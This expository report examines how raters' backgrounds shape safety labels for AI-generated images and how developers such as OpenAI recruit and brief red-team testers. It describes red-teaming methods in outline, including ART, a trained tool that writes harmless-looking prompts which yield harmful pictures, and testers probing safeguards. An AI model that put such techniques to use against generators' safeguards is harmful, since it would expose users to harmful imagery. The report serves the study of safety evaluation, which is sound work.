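The groups' scores overlap heavily. When raters judged how harmful an image was to themselves, a Black rater had a 57% probability of giving a higher score than a white rater, where 50% would mean no difference. The figure was 55% for women compared with men, and 50.3% for the youngest raters compared with the oldest. When raters judged harm to others, the figures for ethnicity and gender fell to 53% and 52%, perhaps because some people recognised that an image that didn't offend them could offend someone else.

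Small average differences between groups can still change how an image is labelled. The team repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else, and averaged each set. The Black, South Asian and Latinx groups each flagged 24 to 28 images as biased that the other raters would probably have passed, or about 5% to 6% of the 450 images in the bias category.

These rates don't apply to a generator's ordinary output. The images came from Adversarial Nibbler, a public contest to provoke unsafe pictures, and the team favoured images on which the submitter and five trained policy raters had disagreed. All six agreed that the image was unsafe for 44% of the contest's entries but only 5.5% of the images in DIVE. The ethnic categories are also broad, with "East Asian" including Middle Eastern raters and "South Asian" including Southeast Asian ones.

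### Measuring agreement within and between groups

The percentage of matching labels can be misleading, because two raters who call nearly everything safe will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. The two labellers for *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* agreed on 95.6% of their gender-bias labels, with a kappa of 0.776, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement.

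DIVE uses a related measure of inter-rater reliability (IRR) that can handle many raters. Its overall value was only 0.24. To see whether a group has a shared view, the team divided agreement within the group by agreement between its members and everyone else, known as cross-replication reliability (XRR):

$$GAI = \frac{IRR}{XRR}$$

A group association index (GAI) above 1 means that members of a group agree with one another more than with outsiders. Black raters aged 18 to 27 had the highest GAI, at 1.39 (0.326/0.235), followed by 1.30 for Black raters aged 28 to 43. East Asian raters aged 44 and over scored 0.83, so they agreed with outsiders more than with one another. After the team corrected for testing many groups, the result was statistically significant only for Black raters as a whole and the two younger groups of Black raters.

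Even in the most cohesive group, agreement was only 0.33, so one member on a panel doesn't reliably represent the group's view. In some tasks, group members agree more with each other. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022) describes a set of labelled tweets where overall agreement was low (0.25), but many demographic groups agreed internally and differed significantly from the majority.

### How much does background explain?

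Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, reanalysed DIVE with a model that separates strict raters from harmful images:

$$H_{ij} = \beta_0 + u_i + v_j + \epsilon_{ij}$$

In the model, the score $H_{ij}$ that rater $i$ gives image $j$ is the sum of an overall average $\beta_0$, the rater's general strictness $u_i$, the image's general severity $v_j$ and a remainder $\epsilon_{ij}$. Adding raters' ethnicity, age and gender reduced the unexplained variation in strictness by 8.9%, so more than 90% of it remained among people with the same recorded characteristics. But the model tests only whether a group is stricter overall, so it could miss a group that objects to only a few kinds of image.

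Country may matter more than DIVE can show, since all its raters lived in two countries. In CulturalFrames, a collection of stereotype ratings for generated images, raters' cultural region accounted for 18.4% of the variation in how strictly they rated. However, raters from each culture judged a different set of images, so differences between the images could explain part of this variation.

Studies of text also find large individual differences. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2023) analyses how offensive 4,309 people in 21 countries found social media comments. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9% for countries and 0.7% for larger regions. People who cared more than others in their country about protecting people from harm tended to rate comments as more offensive.

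Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) trained a model to predict how each of 5,002 people would label toxic comments. Adding people's gender, age, education or sexual orientation didn't significantly improve the predictions, and assigning people to random groups worked about as well. The paper's title, *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, refers to the mistake of assuming that an individual behaves like the average member of a group.

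The groups may still have differed in their average views. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports a strong demographic signal, especially for age, in the larger collection from which Orlikowski and colleagues took their sample, but only a weak one in DICES. Group membership can help predict the labels of someone new to a model, but add little once the model has learned from that person's earlier labels. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, used earlier ratings to write short descriptions of people's values. These predicted new ratings better than demographics did in four of five collections. The exception was a survey of political opinions, where party loyalties helped.

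Differences between groups also depend on the task. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 people chose the better action in written scenarios, and their answers were consistent across demographic groups. Recruiting raters by demographics is therefore a crude way to widen the range of views, but a developer can do it before any rating begins.

### Who writes the guidelines

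A rater's background is only one influence on a label, because the people who write the guidelines decide which reactions count. If the guidelines list only nudity, violence and slurs, a Ghanaian rater would have to approve the picture of the left-handed wave, even if they found it rude.

The policy raters in Adversarial Nibbler followed such written rules. By majority vote, they called 24% of DIVE's images unsafe. They and two automated filters, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, missed many cases of bias that DIVE's raters saw. All three passed the same 307 of the 450 images in the bias category. DIVE favoured images that most of the policy raters had passed, which exaggerates their failures. The team had no demographic data on the policy raters, so it couldn't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the raters' backgrounds.

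DICES points in the opposite direction. In 30% of the conversations, in-house experts who write guidelines for raters rated the conversation unsafe when most of the crowd had rated it safe, and the reverse happened in only 4%. A plausible explanation for both results is that experts notice problems their rules cover more readily than other problems, but neither project tested this.

Davani and colleagues tested the effect of instructions by giving half their participants a definition of extremely offensive language and letting the others use their own. Differences between regions were smaller among people who had the definition, but remained significant. An equivalent test for images would give several sets of guidelines to raters from several backgrounds.

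The rating form also limits what raters can report. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, read the 5,372 comments that DIVE's raters left. Some raters found distorted faces disturbing, although the instructions didn't mention image quality. Others objected to the prompt but found the picture harmless. Nudity sometimes distracted raters from stereotypes in the same image, so a form that allows only one reason could undercount bias.

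### Who does the labelling

Davani and colleagues write that a disproportionate share of the crowd workers who label data come from the Global South. Few published safety datasets report where their raters come from. Saakyan and colleagues searched more than a thousand records and found only eight datasets that reported both raters' demographics and their geographic background, and only two of those datasets contain images.

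DIVE's raters received $22.50 for a session that took 37 minutes on average, or about $36 an hour. They had agreed in advance to see harmful content, and the software hid each image until they chose to view it. Students in Ghana, Nigeria and India tested generators for Rastogi and colleagues. Google paid their universities an average of $120 to $150 per participant and supervisor for a project planned to last 12 weeks, and each university set its own incentives. These sums can't be compared with DIVE's rate without the number of hours worked. The budget at the Punjab site included a counsellor, and about 39% of the students there used the service.

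These students wrote prompts as well as labelling the results, and both projects were research with internal review. Their experience doesn't show what conditions are like for contractors who label disturbing images for companies every day. Neither project documents those contractors' pay, their exposure to these images or who writes their guidelines.

### Ways to combine conflicting labels

Majority vote takes little work. *AnimalFarm* (2026), a study of hateful images of human-like characters, used two annotators, who agreed on 96% of the labels, and a third who settled the rest, so one person's opinion decided the label of each disputed image. The main drawback of majority vote is that it discards minority views, and balanced recruitment doesn't fix this. If half the raters in the earlier example came from the group that objects, only 45% of the panel would see harm, and the image would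 still count as safe.

Scoring each group separately would preserve the 70% and the 20% but require many more raters. If 7 of 10 raters from a group object, the Wilson interval for the share of the whole group that would object runs from 40% to 89%. At DIVE's rate of about 45 cents per rating, 32 ratings cost about $14 per image, compared with $1.35 for three. Group scores also hide disagreement within each group, and someone still has to decide whether to block the image.

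A developer could instead follow the strictest group. Saakyan and colleagues sorted raters' countries into four groups by their cultural values and estimated that 123 of 887 DIVE images (13.9%) were unsafe to exactly one group. This estimate is generous because they counted any score above 0 as a vote for "unsafe". The rate was roughly 10% in most of the datasets, but fell to about 3% overall when they required stronger evidence.

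Following the strictest group's judgments protects minorities but blocks more harmless images, and the team warns of excessive refusals and censorship. False alarms add up, as they do in filters that combine several classifiers. If each of 30 groups had an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless image, at least one would flag it 79% of the time.

The remaining option is to model each rater. Orlikowski and colleagues used a model with a shared network and a separate final layer for each person, which a developer could use to predict how any chosen panel would vote. This requires a record of each person's labels, which creates a privacy risk, and the predictions are often wrong. The developer must still choose the panel.

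Language models are a cheap but poor substitute for diverse raters. When Rastogi and colleagues told a small model to judge images as a member of a given demographic group, its scores correlated with that group's at only about 0.23. Saakyan and colleagues found that language models couldn't reliably predict how different cultural groups would judge text, but a model trained to spot text on which the groups disagreed did better than a simple baseline. Developers could use such a model to decide which items need a larger and more varied panel, though the team hasn't tested this on images.

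## Who tests these models before release, and what are they asked to look for?

Developers' own staff, outside experts and contractors test image and video generators before release, and software does a growing share of the work. OpenAI's published accounts of its testing run from 2022 to 2026. Bias was a listed topic for DALL·E 3's testers, and Sora's testers gave their views on it, but most later accounts deal with prohibited content. Whether the same is true of Google or other developers can't be inferred from one company's record.

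### How OpenAI plans a round of testing

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI organises outside testing. Staff first choose the areas to test, based on early results, known problems with the content policy and expected uses of the product. Ideally, each area comes with a question about who might be harmed, and by whom or what. Staff then recruit testers, decide which version of the model to give them, and write their instructions. The testers can add topics later.

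The topics a company wants tested affect whom it invites. OpenAI prioritised the natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour for the language model GPT-4, but considered experience with misleading images and with bias and representation more relevant for DALL·E 3. Ahmad and colleagues write that the ideal group of testers may vary in profession, education, gender, age, location and language.

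What testers find also depends on which version of the model they receive. An early version without safeguards shows what the generator itself has learned, while a late one is closer to what customers will see after any prompt rewriting. Testers need both to tell whether a correction has worked.

OpenAI has also built an interface that shows several outputs side by side, which could help testers notice a skew. If 90% of a generator's pictures of CEOs showed men, a set of four would show only men 66% of the time, compared with 6% for a generator that drew men and women equally often. One all-male set wouldn't prove much, but it might prompt a tester to make a hundred more pictures and count how many show men.

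Testers usually report a prompt, its output, a category and a risk level. This format works well for a picture that breaks a rule, but a skew has no single offending picture. Staff then check whether an existing policy covers each finding. If none does, they have to decide whether to write a new policy or change how the model should behave. A report of bias may therefore need an extra decision before anyone acts on it.

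### From DALL·E 2 to ChatGPT Images 2.5

The number of DALL·E 2 testers comes from Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). The other details in the table come from OpenAI's system cards, including the *Sora System Card* (2024) and the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025).

| Release | Testers disclosed | Bias in their brief | Other published evidence on bias |
|---|---|---|---|
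| DALL·E 2, 2022 | 23 outside researchers | Any flaw they could find | Example pictures |
| DALL·E 3, October 2023 | Outside experts | One of four listed topics | Test of race and gender in rewritten prompts |
| Sora, December 2024 | 20 named people and the company Scale AI, in nine countries | Testers gave their impressions | No figures |
| ChatGPT's image generator, March 2025 | Members of OpenAI's tester network and Scale AI | Unclear | Shares by gender, race and skin tone |
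| Sora 2, September 2025 | Members of OpenAI's tester network | Not listed | None |
| ChatGPT Images 2.0, April 2026 | A bioweapons expert | Not listed | None |
| ChatGPT Images 2.5, 2026 | None | Not listed | None |

One of the main suggestions from DALL·E 2's testers was to restrict the first release to trusted users. OpenAI agreed and gave access to about 400 people, including employees, board members, academics and artists. The company already knew about the model's bias, since its own document on the model's risks used pictures of lawyers and flight attendants as examples of it. Restricting access meant fewer people saw such pictures, but it didn't change what the model produced.

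Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, told Vox that a small release would also reveal problems that researchers couldn't predict. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI had asked testers to consider weapons, misinformation, sexual imagery, and bias and representation, but it credits an early trial with confirming the model's demographic skew.

OpenAI's bias test for DALL·E 3 scored the rewritten prompts rather than the images. OpenAI also found that the model favoured conventionally attractive people and associated blindness and deafness with particular objects, two problems that counting people by race and gender would miss.

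OpenAI (2025) first tested its March 2025 generator internally, then used the results to choose focus areas for outside testers. The testers explored several priority topics and tried to get past the safeguards. The bias figures came from a separate test, so detecting the skew did not depend on a tester noticing it.

OpenAI has since released a card for ChatGPT Images 2.6. According to OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page, the card covers model capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and image provenance.

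### Sora's testers and their brief

Sora's outside testers worked with more than 15,000 generations between September and December 2024. WIRED's journalists later needed only 250 videos to find a strong gender skew. OpenAI therefore had enough videos to publish figures on bias, but it published none.

The testers' brief explains this better. They spent much of their time testing for prohibited content, such as sexual material, violence, self-harm and misinformation, and looking for weaknesses in the safeguards. They also gave feedback on bias and general performance, but OpenAI doesn't report what they said about bias. Its internal evaluations covered nudity, deceptive election content, self-harm and violence.

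OpenAI listed demographic representation and body image as future work, so it knew bias was an issue in Sora, although it may not have known how large the bias was.

Many more people used Sora before its release, when OpenAI received more than 500,000 requests from over 300 users in more than 60 countries. OpenAI says artists' feedback helped it understand how visible watermarks affected their work and where they needed more creative freedom. It could also have counted who appeared in the resulting videos, much as it had examined pictures from DALL·E 3's early users, but it reports no such count.

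OpenAI's published test of Sora's age classifier also leaves out a known risk. The classifier stops users from animating pictures of realistic children. OpenAI acknowledges that such models may systematically underestimate the age of people from some racial groups. In its test, the classifier mistook 36 of 1,370 realistic adults (2.6%) for children. The company breaks the results down by age and realism but not by race, so readers can't tell whether the errors fell mainly on one group. If they did, adults in that group would have more of their pictures rejected.

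The list of countries and the 20 names aren't enough to answer these questions, because a name doesn't establish someone's ethnicity, age or nationality, and the card gives no demographic breakdown. Even a very diverse group might have missed the skew if each tester was looking for individual videos that broke a rule.

### Narrower briefs since 2025

OpenAI asked Sora 2's testers to look for content that its usage policies prohibit, including sexual material, extremism, self-harm, violence and political persuasion. It also asked them to test its policies on young people and on the use of real people's likenesses. Testers tried uploads and the product's safeguards, and gave feedback on emerging risks. The Sora 2 system card doesn't mention bias or representation.

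OpenAI turned thousands of the testers' prompts into an automated evaluation that measures the share of unsafe videos the safeguards block and the share of harmless videos they let through. The first share ranged from 95.1% for violence and gore to 99.7% for self-harm. A generator that showed every CEO as a man could score 100% on both measures, because each video would be harmless on its own. The results include a category for extremism and hate, which might cover an openly racist video but not the absence of a group across many videos.

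OpenAI's evaluation of ChatGPT Images 2.0 had a similar aim, using prompts written to produce prohibited pictures. An automated grader judged each result ten times, which reduces random errors but can't correct for a kind of failure the grader never detects. For version 2.5, OpenAI reports results in nine categories, none of them for representation, and acknowledges that the automated labels may contain errors.

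To test whether version 2.0 could help a novice make dangerous substances, OpenAI staff generated pictures that might do so and had one bioweapons expert check them. The expert judged a limited number accurate enough to offer some help, and OpenAI added safeguards in response.

OpenAI doesn't explain why bias is missing from these later cards. It may have decided that other risks were more urgent, or bias may be missing because the evaluations are designed to test whether the safeguards enforce rules about prohibited content.

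### Recruiting a standing network

OpenAI accepted applications for its Red Teaming Network until 1 December 2023. It looked for people with relevant expertise, an interest in AI safety, no conflicts of interest and fluency in more than one language. It also sought people from traditionally underrepresented groups and gave priority to diversity of location and field, saying that testing requires varied "lived experiences". OpenAI selects members for each project, so not every member tests every model.

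These criteria describe the people OpenAI hoped to attract. The Sora 2 card omits how many members took part, where they lived and which languages they used. Members are paid and sign non-disclosure agreements, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Invites Domain Experts to Join New Red Teaming Network*, so outsiders may not be able to get these details from them either.

OpenAI has sometimes given more detail. Its *GPT-4o System Card* reports that 65 people tested the final candidates for a model that handles speech, and that bias was among the topics they covered. But a headcount doesn't show who did most of the work. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), about 50 of the 324 crowd workers, all in the United States, produced around 80% of the attacks. Similarly, testers "in nine countries" could include one person in each of eight countries and everyone else in the ninth.

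Demographic figures have limits too. In that project, 115 workers completed a demographic survey, but it was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't link workers' backgrounds to the failures they found. *STAR* (2024), another project on language models, gives the ethnicity, gender, age, disability status and religion of its testers and annotators. About 24% were Black and 56% were women, but all of them lived in the United States. A group that is diverse by American standards may still include nobody who would object to the left-handed wave that Ghanaian students noticed.

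### How companies decide who tests and what happens next

System cards rarely describe what happens between a tester's report and a manager's decision. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) studied this in *Organization Matters* by interviewing 17 people involved in red-teaming in China. They used the first two interviews to refine their questions and the other 15 for the study itself. Of those 15 people, eight had worked with image models and two with video models, but 12 had worked mainly with text.

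Testing often came late. Eleven participants said it began after the software had been built, and four described tests just before release. By then, a serious finding could delay a launch. One tester's boss hinted on the fifth day that the defenders should win, to avoid trouble later. In another case, testers of weather-forecasting software found a fundamental flaw that the defenders couldn't fix, and angry managers ordered the testers to stop.

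Neither case involved bias, but a skew in the training data could cause a similar conflict. Fixing the skew might mean collecting new pictures and retraining the model, whereas a team can still change the instructions for rewriting prompts in the last weeks before release. When testing happens late, teams may therefore make corrections at the end of the pipeline even if the cause is in the training data.

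Managers, clients and regulators also limited what testers looked for. An outside expert on a government project received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the system would reproduce those terms. At a social media company, four people divided up a keyword list and discussed only the words on it. An employee of an online retailer said the company aimed to be the second-least compliant in its industry, because regulators would be unlikely to single it out. Teams that work this way have little reason to look for biases that regulators have not listed.

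Testers often had little power. One government project set six junior testers against 17 senior engineers, and another team consisted of four part-time interns. Only two of the 17 people interviewed were women. One of them said that managers had gradually moved the review of AI-generated pornography from men to women because they considered women less likely to quit. That company assigned the work by gender to keep it staffed, not to find more kinds of failure.

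Few of the testers drew on research with users, and many gave vague answers when asked whom they were protecting. Ren and colleagues recommend testing throughout development and involving users, but they didn't compare companies that do this with companies that don't.

The study contains less about bias in particular. Two participants specialised in racial and religious bias, and the researchers used their early interviews to refine the questions. None of the other 15 listed bias as a field, although several had no fixed field. The researchers recruited through social networks and referrals, so the interviews can't show how common these problems are, in China or elsewhere.

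### Automated testers and the prompts behind them

Of the 15 people in the formal study, 11 had high hopes for automated testing tools but didn't rely on the existing ones, which they called inaccurate or badly suited to their work. Developers still have strong reasons to automate, because a program can repeat thousands of tests whenever the model changes and spares people from seeing some of the disturbing material.

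Many automated tests start from the work of human testers. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts like those its testers had written, and used a GPT-4 classifier to check the system's responses. Ahmad and colleagues give misinformation, sexual content and self-harm as examples of areas where open-ended testing had exposed gaps. In 2025, OpenAI turned thousands of testers' conversations about its new image generator into automated tests.

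Using a program to write variations on testers' prompts preserves what the testers found, but it can also carry over gaps in what they were asked to look for. If no tester tried a prompt for an Ewe surgeon, the program is unlikely to generate such a prompt. The larger set of prompts may then look more thorough without covering any new kind of failure.

*ART* (2024) presents an automated tester trained on prompts written by the public. The researchers chose 81 keywords in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and illegal activity. They searched for each keyword on Lexica, a public gallery of prompts and AI-generated pictures, and collected 1,000 prompts per keyword. They then used software to keep only the harmless-looking prompts that had produced harmful pictures, which left about 15,600.

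The team used these examples to train two models, one to write prompts and the other to suggest changes based on each resulting picture. After several rounds, separate detectors check whether the prompts were harmless and the pictures harmful. The tool succeeded in 56% to 63% of its attempts on three popular open generators. This is evidence that ordinary users can receive harmful pictures without asking for them.

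But the tool was trained on Lexica users' prompts, filtered with the researchers' keywords and other teams' detectors. None of the seven categories covers representation.

*ART* argues that human testing is expensive, that testers' welfare is hard to protect, and that cultural differences between evaluators can introduce errors. Treating those differences as a source of error makes sense if everyone should apply the same definition of nudity, but it makes less sense for a gesture that is rude in Ghana and ordinary in California, because the developer needs to know about that disagreement.

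In at least one recent sample, the people who build test collections for language models also share a background in computer science. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) identifies 107 collections and code repositories. Universities produced 39 alone and 34 with companies, companies alone produced 19, and open-source communities produced 15. All 22 practitioners interviewed for the study had this background, and 15 were PhD students. Only three worked in industry, partly because most of the invited industry practitioners didn't take part, so the sample is little evidence of how companies test privately.

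Automation could be especially useful for finding skews in how often different groups appear, because counting people by hand across many pictures is slow. A developer could add an output audit to a tool like *ART*, but adding a keyword wouldn't be enough, because its detectors judge one prompt and picture at a time.

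## Do different testers find different failures?

Different testers probably find different failures, partly because they notice different problems in the same output. The clearest evidence comes from tests of a language model. Two large public projects on image generators collected thousands of failures, including some missing from standard lists of harms, but neither shows how much the failures found depended on who the testers were.

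### The arithmetic of detection

Suppose each tester has a probability $p$ of triggering a particular failure and recognising it. The probability that at least one of $n$ independent testers finds it is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

If each tester has a 2% chance of finding a failure, 20 testers have a 33% chance of finding it between them, and 100 testers have an 87% chance. If each tester's chance is 50%, five testers have a 97% chance, so a few well-placed testers can do better than a much larger group.

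To find a failure, a tester must first trigger it and then recognise it. If $t$ is the chance that they trigger it and $r$ is the chance that they then recognise it, their chance of finding it is $p = t \times r$. Suppose that any tester has a 50% chance of producing the picture of the left-handed wave. If 4% of outsiders would object to it, an outsider's $p$ is 2%. If everyone from the community would object, an insider's $p$ is 50%. Other failures are hard for an outsider even to trigger. For example, few people outside southern India would think to ask for a performer of Yakshagana, a dance drama from Karnataka.

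The formula assumes that testers work independently, make the same effort and have the same $p$. Testers who share a brief aren't independent. If there is a 50% chance that the brief steers everyone away from a topic, even a thousand testers will find a failure there at most half the time. A headcount also overstates $n$ when a few people do most of the work. Because $p$ is specific to each failure, five people who know one culture well can't replace a varied team.

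### An open contest

Adversarial Nibbler, the contest that supplied DIVE's images, was open to anyone online. Its first round ran from July to October 2023 (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, *Adversarial Nibbler*, 2024). Participants typed a prompt, saw up to 12 pictures from DALL·E 2 and versions of Stable Diffusion, and submitted any they considered harmful. The organisers wanted harmless-looking prompts that produced harmful pictures, and offered places on a leaderboard and a chance to publish as incentives.

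In that round, 88 people submitted 1,518 pairs of prompts and pictures. Website statistics suggest that about 58% of participants were in North America, 21% in Asia and 13% in Europe. Nobody in Africa visited the page for entering prompts. One person submitted about 37% of the pairs, while half of the participants submitted three or fewer.

Five professional raters then checked each submission. They came from a pool of 14, which Quaye and colleagues thought was probably much less diverse than the participants. The table shows how many submissions received each label.

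| Kind of harm | From participants | From at least one rater | From at least three raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit imagery | 821 | 828 | 769 |
| Violent or graphic imagery | 322 | 386 | 214 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 3 |

Participants and raters labelled similar numbers of pictures as sexual, but participants saw a stereotype in 407 pictures, while a majority of raters saw one in only 3. Quaye and colleagues suggest that people's backgrounds and experiences strongly influence what they regard as a stereotype. Raters may also have seen fewer stereotypes because they judged one picture at a time, whereas a participant had seen up to 12 and could notice that they all showed the same kind of person.

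A failure a tester finds can therefore disappear when someone else checks it. If each outsider has a 4% chance of objecting to the left-handed wave, at least three out of five will object only about 0.06% of the time. The contest's scoring may also have discouraged such reports. Participants earned points for each rater who judged the prompt safe and the picture unsafe, so they had a reason to look for failures the raters would recognize.

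Quaye and colleagues acknowledge that the contest covers harm in individual pictures, not skews across many.

### Students in Ghana, Nigeria and India

Several of the contest's organisers then worked on PLACES, the project that collected the left-handed wave. Rastogi and colleagues chose universities in Cape Coast in Ghana, Kano in Nigeria, and Mangalore and Phagwara in India. None is a national capital, and the two Indian cities are far smaller than Delhi or Mumbai.

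Before testing began, the team held online workshops on how image generators work and what harm they can do. In one example, the prompt "A model walking on a ramp" had produced only white women. At later sessions on campus, students looked for local metaphors and symbols that a generator might misrepresent. Some participants in Nigeria flagged a picture of a cat's eye as harmful because they associated cats with witchcraft. A tester without that association would probably see nothing harmful in the picture.

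The students used almost the same submission form as the contest's participants but received much more guidance. University staff advised them daily and checked their submissions. The researchers met these supervisors every week and encouraged students to draw on their own lives, surroundings and languages. Each month they shared examples of original prompts and of repetitive ones to avoid, such as "Indian man".

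The table compares PLACES with the contest, which had grown since its first round.

| | Adversarial Nibbler | PLACES |
|---|---|---|
| People who submitted | 104 | 524 |
| Pairs of prompts and pictures | 3,025 | 26,139 |
| Different prompts | 2,396 | 20,553 |
| Prompts with a cultural reference | 74% | 58% |
| Languages that software detected | 21 | 25 to 55 per site |

The number of people in PLACES may be too low, because 58% of the records from Karnataka don't identify the student.

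Surprisingly, a higher proportion of prompts contained a cultural reference in the contest than in PLACES. PLACES had a wider range of references, with higher shares about food, places, rituals, social life and law, while many of the contest's references concerned art. The percentages are a crude measure of local knowledge, because the language model that counted the references counted a nationality the same as the name of a local dish.

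Only 83 prompts appear in both collections. This is weak evidence that different testers find different failures, since people rarely write the same sentence twice and two contests in the same city might overlap just as little. A map that places prompts with similar meanings close together is more informative. It shows that prompts about violence, jobs and nudity came from all four sites, but some clusters came almost entirely from one site or one country. Submissions from India targeted religion more often, and those from Ghana and Nigeria targeted race or ethnicity more often.

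Some students mixed English with local languages, as many people in these places do in everyday conversation. Testing only in English leaves a gap in coverage for these users.

### Failures that didn't fit the form

The form listed four kinds of harm: sexual imagery, violence, stereotypes, and hate or harassment. Rastogi and colleagues analysed the comments that students in Ghana, Karnataka and Punjab left under "other". Students in Nigeria left too few comments to include.

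Some pictures broke a local custom or taboo. A student in Karnataka asked for Indian children greeting their elders with respect, and the model drew a child shaking hands. The student had expected the child to touch the elders' feet. Students also objected to pictures of people entering a temple in sandals, the Indian flag used as a blanket, and Ghana's Ga people fishing on a Tuesday, which their custom forbids.

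Other comments described missing or confused cultures. When asked for Diwali, a model drew scenes from Holi, a different festival. It gave the goddess Saraswati a guitar instead of a veena, a traditional Indian string instrument. The prompt "A religious Indian" produced only Hindus, and "bride in Indian marriage" produced only North Indian ceremonies. Researchers already knew about erasure and stereotyping, so PLACES mostly adds local detail here. The broken customs and taboos are better evidence of a gap in the standard categories.

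It isn't always clear whether the generator made a mistake. The student who objected to fishing on a Tuesday had asked for that, and someone making a film about the taboo might need such a picture. The handshake is more clearly a mistake, because the student asked for respect and the model got the gesture wrong. Rastogi and colleagues leave open how developers should respond when a picture matches the prompt but breaks a local norm.

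The analysis may also have missed some failures. A language model grouped the comments before the researchers read them, and the researchers dropped themes with fewer than five examples. This cutoff keeps one-off complaints out of the results, but it could also remove a rare failure that only one or two students knew enough to recognise.

### What PLACES can and can't prove

PLACES shows that students in these four cities, with this training and support, could find thousands of pictures that they considered harmful. It doesn't show that their backgrounds caused their results to differ from the contest's. The students had workshops, pay or other rewards, and regular feedback, and they were explicitly asked for local material. There were also five times as many students as contest participants, and they tested a partly different set of models. Their own supervisors checked their submissions,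 while professional raters checked the contest's.

Researchers could isolate the effect of testers' backgrounds by giving students in Ohio and in Cape Coast the same workshops, pay, hours and models, and asking both groups to look for failures in both places. If the Ohio students found few of the Ghanaian failures, local knowledge would be the likely explanation.

Comparing the four sites with one another is fairer, because they followed mostly the same procedure. The distinct clusters of prompts suggest that place affects what people test, but the sites differed in more than culture. The Indian universities paid fixed amounts and set weekly quotas, while those in Ghana and Nigeria paid per prompt. One workshop example showed an Indian man to students in India and an African man to students in Ghana and Nigeria, which could have steered them towards different subjects.

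The clusters also describe only the prompts, so they don't show which failures an outsider would have missed. A tester in California could type "An African man waving" and get the same picture. To measure how recognition differs, researchers would have to show the students' pictures, without the comments, to people elsewhere and ask them what was wrong.

Local students don't represent everyone in their region either. Rastogi and colleagues point out that their participants were younger and more educated than the general population, and probably more exposed to western media. The training was in English. A farmer and a student from the Kano area might object to different pictures.

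Neither project tested a video generator. Video generators could get more customs wrong than image generators, because videos also show how people move, speak and take turns.

*Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) describes tests of language models, including one for bias against women, in which the automated red team changed but the model stayed the same. How discriminatory a model appeared depended heavily on which red team tested it. This is good evidence that the choice of tester matters, but the testers were software, not people from different backgrounds.

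*PersonaTeaming* (2025) tries to add some human variety to automated testing by having a program rewrite prompts from the viewpoint of a red-teaming expert or an ordinary user. This could broaden the range of prompts, but no persona will enable a program to detect a breach of the Tuesday taboo if it has no information about that taboo.

### Did the findings lead to fixes?

Neither paper reports that a developer changed an image generator because of what the testers found. Quaye and colleagues published their data so that developers could test models and safety filters with it. They withheld results for each model, partly to avoid helping people exploit particular weaknesses, so outsiders can't use the paper to check whether any one model improved.

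PLACES used older models, including Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Google's Imagen 2, so its failures may not occur in current products. Many of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, and Google may have used the findings internally, but the paper doesn't describe any changes. Anyone can run the public prompts on a newer generator, but students from the same universities would need to judge the results, because a safety filter would be a poor substitute. ShieldGemma 2, which checks for sexual, violent and dangerous content, classed 55.5% of the PLACES pictures as safe.

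The right fix would depend on the failure. More pictures of Diwali with accurate captions might stop a model from confusing it with Holi, but more training data can't settle whether a generator should refuse to draw a Ga fisherman at sea on a Tuesday.

### Matching testers to the group concerned

*STAR* comes closer to isolating the effect of testers' backgrounds. In January 2024, 225 people in the United States held 8,360 conversations with a language model, trying to make it break rules. When the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the instructions named a group to target, such as Black women. Members of that group were meant to carry out half of these attacks, and outsiders the other half. Annotators from inside and outside the group then judged whether the model had broken the rule.

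| | Group members | Outsiders | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators saw a breach of the hate-speech rule | 50% | 41% | under 0.01 |
| Annotators saw a breach of the stereotype rule | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Attackers made the model break any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |
| Attackers made the model break the targeted rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |

Across both rules, group members saw a breach in 45% of cases and outsiders in 39%. (The main text gives 30% for outsiders, but the paper's tables give 38% or 39%.) Group members were therefore more likely to recognise hate speech (a higher $r$ in the formula), but the study found no clear evidence that they were better at provoking it (a higher $t$).

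Six points is far smaller than the gap between 2% and 50% in the earlier example. *STAR* covers broad American groups, and most Americans will recognise many of the insults aimed at these groups. The gap could be much larger for a custom that outsiders have never heard of, but *STAR* didn't test this.

Group members and outsiders also differed in what they objected to. Members more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes, while outsiders seemed more likely to object when the model failed to challenge a prejudiced remark from the user. The instructions said that people who belong to a group are best placed to judge harm to it, which may have increased the difference by encouraging members to report more.

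The instructions testers receive may also affect which failures they find. In a sample of the project's conversations, 42% fell into two clusters about gender bias and racism, compared with 6% for an earlier project at Anthropic and 3% for a public contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference. The earlier project and the contest gave testers more freedom, but they also involved different people and models, so the instructions may not explain the whole gap.

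### Testing for stereotypes about oneself

In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked 20 South Koreans who were students or graduates of universities outside the Seoul area to provoke chatbots into repeating prejudice against people like them. South Koreans call these universities *jibangdae*, a derogatory term, and the stigma can affect people's job and marriage prospects.

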